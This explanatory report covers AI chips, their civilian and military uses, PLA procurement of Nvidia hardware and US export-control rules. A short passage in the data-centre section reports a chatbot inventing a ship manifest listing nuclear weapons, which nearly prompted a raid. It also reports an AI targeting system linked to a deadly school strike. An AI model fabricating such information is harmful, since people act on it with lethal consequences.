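# Military uses of AI chips and US-China negotiation over computing power

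## AI chips, dual-use goods and the two countries' positions

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models require. The best known, such as the H200, come from the American company Nvidia. The leading Chinese line is Huawei's Ascend series. Banks, hospitals, chatbot companies and armed forces all use AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most powerful ones to China, chiefly to keep them from the Chinese military. China objects to these export controls and is building its own industry to replace the chips it cannot buy. By 2026 it was also holding its companies back from buying chips that the United States had agreed to let them buy. The dispute underlies the two governments' talks on trade and AI safety, including the 2026 summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

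### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and AI computing is "dominated by matrix multiplication" (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*), which means multiplying grids of those numbers together. A laptop's central processor can do this, but slowly, because it is designed to carry out varied instructions one after another. An AI chip gives most of its silicon to thousands of units that multiply and add at the same time. Peake reports that Google's first chip of this kind ran neural networks at 29 times the speed of an ordinary processor, with 80 times better energy efficiency.

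Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides an AI chip into logic, which does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic. The memory is a stack of thin silicon layers right beside the logic, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. If the memory is too slow, the expensive logic sits idle until the data arrives.

Training builds a model. The chips run the unfinished model over huge amounts of text, images or other data, measure how wrong its outputs are, adjust its numbers slightly and repeat. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or do tasks, and the numbers stay fixed. Training speed depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. So does inference speed while the model takes in a question, but when the model writes its answer, the chip has to keep re-reading the model's numbers, and speed depends mainly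 on memory. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, but Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend version with faster memory may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar if it sells for about $20,000. A country short of the best chips, such as China, may therefore find it easier to run models than to train them.

The largest jobs need many chips in one cluster. Training a very large model takes roughly 10²⁶ operations. An H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so one H100 would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years. Fifty thousand of them would need a little over three weeks if they coordinated perfectly. In practice they take longer, because each chip handles part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, and chips sit idle longer as the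 cluster grows. Builders therefore put the chips on one site and spend heavily on the links between them. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei, whose chips are individually weaker, joins 384 across 16 racks.

Frontier compute means the large pools of AI chips needed to train and run the most capable models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of a large Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

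### Who makes them, and who has them

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China design them. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei now depends mostly on SMIC, China's leading manufacturer. Both manufacturers need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with a smaller share from the American firm Micron. TSMC then joins logic and memory in one package, a step that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies as the industry's main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

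The United States has a strong but indirect position in the AI chip supply chain. US companies lead in chip design and in the software that programmers use to run the chips, and Washington has used its control over technology and influence over allies to restrict what foreign factories and toolmakers may sell to China. But the chips are made abroad. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI warns in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that almost all the computing power behind notable AI models depends on chips from a single foundry in Taiwan, which leaves the supply fragile for everyone, including the United States.

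China has companies at nearly every step of making AI chips, but most of them trail their foreign competitors. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made replacements for those machines until after 2030. Memory is currently the tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, made so little high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2026 that Huawei appears to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around a slower kind. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

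As a result, Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips against 5.9 million from Nvidia, and because each Ascend is also much weaker, Huawei's total comes to under 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Even at the upper end of the error range, it reaches only 6%. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together, which Epoch AI thinks is arguably where it is most competitive with Nvidia. China has its own strong hold on another part of the supply chain, rare earth refining.

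National shares of computing power are harder to estimate than these production figures. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. This unit ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. By this kind of measure, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, and the gap between that 18% and its 10% of computing power is a fair measure of how much weaker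 its chips are.

A count by owner gives China a lower share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone held about 25%. That count leaves out smuggled chips. Google's share was about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total near 20 million and a recorded Chinese holding of a little over 1 million. Epoch AI separately estimates smuggling through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Adding this would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%, most likely 8% or 9%, which is close to the October figure. The smuggling estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, and the ownership count also omits the computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China can therefore use more computing power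 than it holds, but nobody has measured the difference well.

Commentators express these shares as ratios. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing power, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Both estimates fit the evidence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China a 15% share, but that figure is older and rests on a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

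### One chip, civilian and military work

Companies own most of this hardware. Large AI computers were first used for government and university science, but industry quickly took over, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* documents. By the end of 2025, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Few defence ministries could match that, so an armed force that wants frontier compute will probably have to rent it from civilian firms, share it with them or take it over.

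A dual-use good is one with both civilian and military uses. In export law, the term also refers to a category of goods that companies may trade freely at home but may need a licence to send abroad. Cruise missiles are outside this category because only armed forces use them, so blocking a sale does not deprive civilians of anything. Bread ovens are also outside it. Armies use them, but a good oven does not make an army fight noticeably better, so governments do not restrict their export.

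AI chips are harder to regulate than many other dual-use goods. The military versions of many such goods need an extra feature, such as finer precision in a machine tool or radiation resistance in a satellite part, and rules can target that feature. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can, without alteration, train a model that picks out vehicles in satellite photographs, because both jobs use the same multiplications. An operator switches between them by loading different software and data, which doesn't change how the hardware looks. The best chip for civilian work is also the best for military work, so a limit on performance restricts both.

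A model that a company trained to read invoices and write code can also sort intelligence reports. Only the inference is then military, and it can run on whatever chips are free. Parrack uses this flexibility to argue that the American lead in computing power would let the United States run far more AI workers than China across its economy "and, if needed, the military". He means this to reassure Americans, but a planner in Beijing could read it as a description of the threat.

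### How each government sees the other

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and research between its civilian economy and its armed forces. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 became chair of a new commission to direct it. The policy involves opening military contracts to private companies, funding research with both civilian and military uses in mind, and sharing results between the two sectors. For AI, it implies treating a civilian advance in image recognition or drones as potentially military from the start. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the policy to reports that Chinese firms used AI and public data during the 2026 Iran war to sell information about US force movements.

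Many American officials conclude that no Chinese buyer can safely be treated as civilian. The policy gives them grounds for suspicion, and the same commentary, discussing carmakers, also cites Chinese security and intelligence laws that bind private companies. But a policy of sharing does not prove that any particular company shares, and Chinese internet firms presumably use AI chips mostly as American ones do, to recommend videos, answer questions and sell advertising.

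The United States has no policy by that name, but its armed forces also buy commercial AI. By March 2026 the Pentagon had cleared Grok, Elon Musk's AI system, for use in classified settings. It had also blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. An American company could publicly refuse its own military, which is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing, but the Pentagon penalized it for refusing.

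Chinese officials have emphasised this. Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, warned that giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" risked a loss of control over the technology. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military dominance and called for international rules centred on the United Nations, according to the bilingual text of his statement in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (roughly, "military AI must stay under human direction"). The same month, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about news that the US Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power grids with leading AI companies. The spokeswoman called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S.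 Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). Both statements serve diplomatic purposes as well as offering analysis, and neither says much about how the PLA, China's armed forces, uses AI. Their underlying concern is still plausible, given that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States.

American policy rests on the idea, as CSIS explains it, that restricting chips limits China's ability to train the most advanced AI models independently. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy state the fear behind the policy, that an authoritarian lead in AI would bring "repression at home and military dominance abroad". Factories could not meet demand for AI chips in 2026, and a policy paper from CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that this scarcity strengthens the case for controls because it gives the United States more leverage and more reason to care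 where each chip goes.

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reply that the controls shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to build its own chips faster. There is evidence for this. Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites analysts who expect Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China. Supporters can answer that Huawei's output is still under 4% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips have so far replaced only a small part of what the controls keep out.

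China's conduct suggests that it takes the risk of depending on foreign chips as seriously as the risk of a shortage. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that China is pursuing every layer of the technology, from chips upwards. President Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to Chinese buyers, but Chinese restrictions on purchases hindered sales. According to reports as of late May 2026, the Commerce Department had issued some licences, but no H200s had arrived.

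The same AI chips can do civilian or military work, which makes their use hard for both governments to judge. A US official who approves a sale to a Chinese e-commerce company cannot tell from the hardware whether it will later train a model for the PLA. China faces similar uncertainty about how much of the capacity in Virginia's new data centres would serve the Pentagon in a crisis, and the companies that own it may not know either.

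## What armed forces do with AI chips, and how many they need

A missile seeker, an intelligence analyst's chatbot and a nuclear explosion simulation can all run on AI chips, but they need very different amounts of computing, mostly because of where the chips are. A missile has to carry its own chip and power supply, while a data centre can use thousands of chips for one job.

### On board drones and missiles

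The chip on a drone or missile takes in images from a camera, heat sensor or radar. It runs a small recognition model that engineers have already trained on bigger machines. The model outputs a label and a position ("ship, slightly left of centre"), which the steering system uses to correct its course. Such a model needs roughly 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is at most 3×10¹² operations a second, under 1% of what an H200 achieves in practice. An H200 would also be impractical on a small quadcopter because it draws up to 700 watts, several times what the quadcopter uses to fly.

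Weapons that recognise their targets are older than the chips the United States now restricts. The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, in service since 2018, uses its own sensors to pick out the right ship. China's armed forces want comparable abilities. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of PLA requests to suppliers. Some were for software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter or to improve the homing of torpedoes, and small models can do both jobs.

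Drone swarms need more computing power. The PLA asked in one request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and in another for a system that uses a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command unmanned vehicles. The drones can fly on small chips, but the software that divides up their tasks needs a server if it runs a language model. The Pentagon wants such servers close to the fighting, in containers that troops can move.

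### In data centres

Intelligence analysis, targeting and planning mostly happen in data centres, because they combine more information than any one aircraft collects. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines sensor data and intelligence reports to give commanders a picture of the battlefield with possible targets marked. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He did not compare this with a campaign fought without Maven, so the figure is better evidence of the war's pace than of how much Maven contributed.

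Maven also gives its users access to commercial frontier models. It used Anthropic's Claude until the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, then moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By September the Pentagon had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company changes every month.

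Most of the Pentagon's workforce uses AI through GenAI.mil, a portal opened in December 2025 for office work and other routine tasks. The portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes these versions as open to all 3 million military and civilian staff. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026 the figure was 1.7 million, about half a million of whom used it almost every day, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher number in its title. The two counts are inconsistent, but both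 exceed half the workforce.

Armed forces use AI widely, but not always well. One official told Vincent that he or she got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, which lacked the connections to email and other software that make the models productive. There have also been serious errors. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that US commanders almost sent a strike team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot invented a manifest listing nuclear weapons. He also attributes an air strike that killed more than a hundred people at an Iranian primary school to officials' reliance on an AI targeting system.

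The public knows little about which company's model the military uses for which job. The Intercept had to sue for the contract records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Those records cover the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The Pentagon runs these models on the same classes of chip as civilian companies, but its secret work needs separate buildings and networks. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and he has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a set of data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Stanley is worried about supply, saying "We don't have the capacity", and wants staff to choose smaller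 models where those are good enough. In November 2026 the Army offered developers land at nine bases for commercial data centres with their own power plants. A data centre on an army base could therefore serve civilian customers, so its location would not reliably show whether its use was military.

Chinese requests are for many of the same uses. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract key facts, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted software that would read news and social media and forecast unrest abroad. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was particularly interested in decision aids, which it sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they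 thought would take human planners 48 hours. The quality of the assessments is harder to judge than their speed.

Much of the PLA's interest is in finding American ships and submarines. Submarine-detection systems use sonar recordings and ocean temperatures to list probable contacts. The PLA also wants propaganda tools, including a system to build a searchable library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Generating video and analysing long sensor records both need data-centre chips, though a few servers may be enough.

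### In cyber operations

In cyber operations, AI processes network scans, software code and stolen data to find weaknesses to exploit, set out the steps of an attack or warn defenders of an intruder. A language model that does this work needs a server with one or more data-centre chips, and probing thousands of networks at once requires many more.

In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the notice in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, but acknowledge that public documents reveal little about China's offensive abilities. There is even less evidence about the United States, mainly the reported talks about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids.

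Some military work done on AI chips involves no AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* relays a New York Times account of a PLA cybersecurity unit that sought servers with Nvidia A100s, a 2020 chip, to run the password-cracking program hashcat. Hashcat makes huge numbers of guesses in parallel, which AI chips do well. A limit on AI chips therefore also restricts some older kinds of military computing.

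### In weapons simulation

Engineers simulate weapons to avoid building and firing them. They enter a design's shape and materials, and software uses the laws of physics to calculate an aircraft's radar reflection, a missile's heat trail or a warhead's yield. Such simulation is older than AI and often needs high-precision numbers, whereas AI chips reach their advertised speeds on low-precision ones. But many data-centre chips can handle both, and engineers increasingly train AI models to approximate the slow physics calculations.

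The United States runs nuclear weapons simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer in California with more than 40,000 AMD processors. The known Chinese requests are much smaller. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to study how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion. Another buyer wanted a server with H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, for a simulation system. A third, in July 2024, asked for 10 million core-hours, about what 10,000 ordinary processor cores deliver in six weeks, on a supercomputer whose owner could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. According to the Times account, some of the units that sought Nvidia hardware work on nuclear explosions, but this does not show that China's warhead designers depend on Nvidia.

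### What the PLA's purchase records contain

Nearly all the public evidence about the PLA's use of AI chips comes from notices that it posts online to attract suppliers. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), an early study of these notices, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. It found no orders for high-end chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers.

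The 97 chips would fill about a dozen servers. Seven Chinese vendors supplied them. None of the vendors was on a US list of restricted buyers, and probably none of the sales required a licence. CSET concluded that the United States could not stop this trade by targeting individual suppliers, and proposed controls based on the technical features of chips. The United States adopted such controls later the same year. CSET also warned that a complete embargo could alienate allies and harm the American chip industry.

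*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), the next large study, looked at suppliers. It used keywords and a language model, with human checks on a sample, to identify 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA announced in 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 winners, and the study examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies and institutes with old defence ties. But almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and this group won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and the great majority were under no US sanctions.

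American officials who check Chinese buyers against a sanctions list will therefore miss most of the PLA's AI suppliers. This is the study's most useful finding for chip policy. It is weaker evidence about whether military-civil fusion has succeeded, because McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy had led these companies to supply the PLA, and some of them probably have state ties they do not advertise.

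The 2,090 awards with a published value total only $535.5 million, about 8% of the estimated cost of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The average award is about $256,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip Nvidia server. The PLA announced 1,249 awards between May and December 2024, about a fifth more than in the same months of 2023.

Probasco and colleagues then studied more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The subjects ranged from orbital warfare to facial recognition at base gates. The notices were often surprisingly frank, presumably because companies new to defence work need a clear description of what the PLA wants.

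DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, quickly became popular with the PLA. In a 2025 investigation, republished by the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year that referred to DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Qwen. It also found that PLA affiliates were seeking Huawei chips and, in some cases, using them. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a parallel study by the Jamestown Foundation, counted dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek, though Reuters could not verify every tender in it. DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions, and Huawei declined to comment.

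The largest collection of chip requests, which appeared in June 2026, comes from an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) maps 374 companies involved in the trade, including shell firms and businesses that rent out computing power. Some suppliers hid American chips inside servers that they sold as Chinese. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* adds that PLA units and academies asked for particular models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, reports that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching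 China in September 2026, partly through university purchases.

These studies all rely on procurement requests, which show what a unit wanted but not whether a supplier delivered, the chips worked or an operational force ever used the result. Tenders alone therefore don't justify the phrase "continued procuring" in Costello's title. The studies also miss classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. Public notices are a skewed sample, because the PLA uses them to find new vendors for small projects. Outsiders cannot easily check CSET's 2026 study, because the individual requests are no longer online and CSET withholds references to them. The studies prove that parts of the PLA wanted American chips and still wanted them after the controls, but they cannot establish how many chips the PLA has or what share of its computing is American.

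### How many chips a job takes

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about four more operations per parameter for each token, to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running a model therefore takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, and training it takes about 6 × parameters × tokens.

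At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its peak speed, an H200 does about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for training. Suppose a military laboratory wants to adapt a finished 70-billion-parameter model to its own reports and manuals, and has 10 billion tokens of them, the equivalent of about 75,000 books. The job takes

6 × (7×10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2×10²¹ operations.

One server with eight H200s does 3.2×10¹⁵ operations a second and would finish the training in about 15 days. Standard training of a model this size needs about as much memory as the eight chips have in total, so engineers might train only a small set of added parameters or use a second server. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s could do the job in about a week, because the H100 matches the H200 in arithmetic speed, though it has less memory.

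A 2025 US rule placed the frontier for building a model from scratch at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The table compares four jobs, all at 40% utilisation.

| Job | Operations | Time on one eight-chip H200 server | H200s needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a million reports of 1,000 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.4×10²⁰ | 12 hours | 1 |
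| Adapt that model on 10 billion tokens | 4.2×10²¹ | 15 days | 4 |
| Train a model of GPT-4's class | 10²⁵ | 99 years | 10,000 |
| Train a model at 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 990 years | 100,000 |

The last row overstates the computing now needed to train a leading model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A run half that size would still occupy 10,000 H200s for almost five months, and the experiments and failed attempts that precede a successful run would require additional computing.

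Military use can therefore go unnoticed in civilian totals. If the PLA could use 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of Chinese companies' recorded holdings at the end of 2025, it could carry out some 2,500 adaptations like the one above every month. No estimate of China's computing power is accurate enough to reveal such a share, because estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million. The alleged smuggling cases tallied by Epoch AI involve about 157,000 chips, whereas the PLA's 540 known requests would add up to fewer than 9,000 even if each had been for sixteen chips, which is probably too high.

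American military use is also small compared with commercial computing capacity. If the Pentagon's half a million heavy users each put 100,000 tokens a day through a 70-billion-parameter model, about 200 H200s running steadily could do the calculations. Larger models, slow text generation and heavier demand during office hours might raise that to several thousand, still only about a thousandth of what Google alone holds.

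However, nobody can build a frontier model on a few hidden servers. At the same utilisation, all of Horinger would take about five weeks to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can find a site that large but cannot see what its owner is training there, which limits what inspectors could learn from a visit.

### Do frontier chips matter to armed forces?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China does not need American chips to build its military, and that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. Much of the evidence supports him. Chips on weapons are small. The data-centre chips in PLA procurement notices are few and often old, such as Nvidia's V100 (introduced in 2017) and A100 (2020). Many notices require Chinese technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates using Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. At that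 rate, Huawei would take only a few days to make as many chips as the PLA is known to have asked for, even on the generous count. No plausible export rule could stop the PLA from getting so few chips.

Huang has an interest in selling chips, and his claim about reliance is hard to reconcile with the 540 requests. The units that made them evidently thought Nvidia's products were worth the security risk and the trouble of getting them. His claim that China does not need the chips is more plausible.

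The best reply to Huang is that chips can help the PLA even if it doesn't buy them itself. McFaul and Bresnick point out that companies, not the Chinese government, appear to train China's most capable models. Many of those models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. Because the PLA then uses the same models for military purposes, they argue, anything that slows the companies will eventually slow the PLA. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, likewise counts both direct and indirect help to the PLA. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* (2025), an advocacy piece, goes furthest, claiming that any export of advanced AI chips to China "must be understood as supporting its military". That is too strong, because a chip used only to recommend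 videos does nothing for the PLA beyond whatever its owner's profits later pay for.

The Pentagon's behaviour supports the reply better than any PLA notice does. It is putting general-purpose models that nobody designed as weapons on its secret networks. Michael said American troops would have been worse off if they had depended on a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Stanley's office evidently agrees, since Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". It would be hard for officials with these views of their own models to regard China's as harmless.

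Still, the models that the PLA has asked for are behind the frontier, which weakens the argument. The laboratory with the sixteen H100s wanted models of 70 and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest available at the time. The larger was probably DeepSeek's version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta gives away. Chip controls do not stop anyone from downloading it. They may keep Chinese companies some months behind, which would delay the PLA's access to each new model by some months, but armed forces also lose time in putting models to use. The American official who worked faster at home, for example, already had a frontier-model portal at the office. Probasco and colleagues warn that the American lead in models does not guarantee a lead in military use. Their co-author Bresnick, in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, writes of a "limited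 ability" to constrain China's military modernisation at all.

Quantity may matter more than access to the newest model. One server can process a million reports in half a day, but a force that wants to analyze every satellite image of the western Pacific, or run tens of thousands of AI agents against an enemy's networks, needs frontier-scale compute for inference. Neither the United States nor China is known to operate at that scale. If either begins to, a large stock of civilian chips would become a military reserve, and the restrictions on China would limit the size of China's reserve as well as the quality of the models that run on it.

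Supporters and opponents of the controls thus disagree mainly about how good a model has to be for military use. The hardware China already has seems sufficient for translation, image recognition and password cracking. In planning and cyber attack, where the opponent adapts, a small advantage could be decisive. The military case for restricting frontier chips depends heavily on how much worse an armed force would fight with last year's model, which CSET's studies do not measure.

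## How US export rules try to separate civilian from military buyers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, cannot monitor how a chip is used after it reaches China. It therefore has to judge a sale in advance by how powerful the chip is, who is buying it, what the buyer says it is for, and who else will be able to use it over a network. Chinese buyers and their suppliers have found ways round all four tests.

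The US introduced the controls mainly for military reasons. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) stated that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers for military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and for calculations in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau's announcement added that the rules would restrict China's ability to make such chips as well as buy them. Public purchase records for 2020 show the PLA buying only 97 AI chips, which suggests that the bureau restricted the whole Chinese market to reach a tiny part of it.

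### Chip performance

The bureau measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip usually does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, and the highest result at any bit length is the one that matters. A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the top controlled category, which needs a licence for China. For the H200 and the weakened H20, the sums are:

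H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit, and the H20's is about half the limit. The next table adds three other chips and shows how fast each chip reads its memory, which TPP does not measure.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
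| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The formula does not take the buyer into account. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824 whoever buys it, so the limit applies equally to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile laboratory. It falls mostly on civilians because they want far more chips. Alibaba needs tens of thousands, while the PLA laboratory in the procurement notices wanted sixteen. The bureau could not lower the limit far enough to cover the chips on weapons without also covering ordinary phones and laptops. A drone that does 3 trillion 8-bit operations a second needs a TPP of about 24, one two-hundredth of the threshold. The advantage of a performance limit is that officials can check it by testing a chip's speed in a laboratory, whereas they have no way to measure a buyer's intentions.

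Manufacturers can also design chips to fit under a published limit. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached a performance score of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 without reducing their computing speed, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report on the model (2024). PLA units later asked suppliers for systems built on DeepSeek's models, so chips that the rule had allowed Nvidia to sell to China contributed to military software within about two years.

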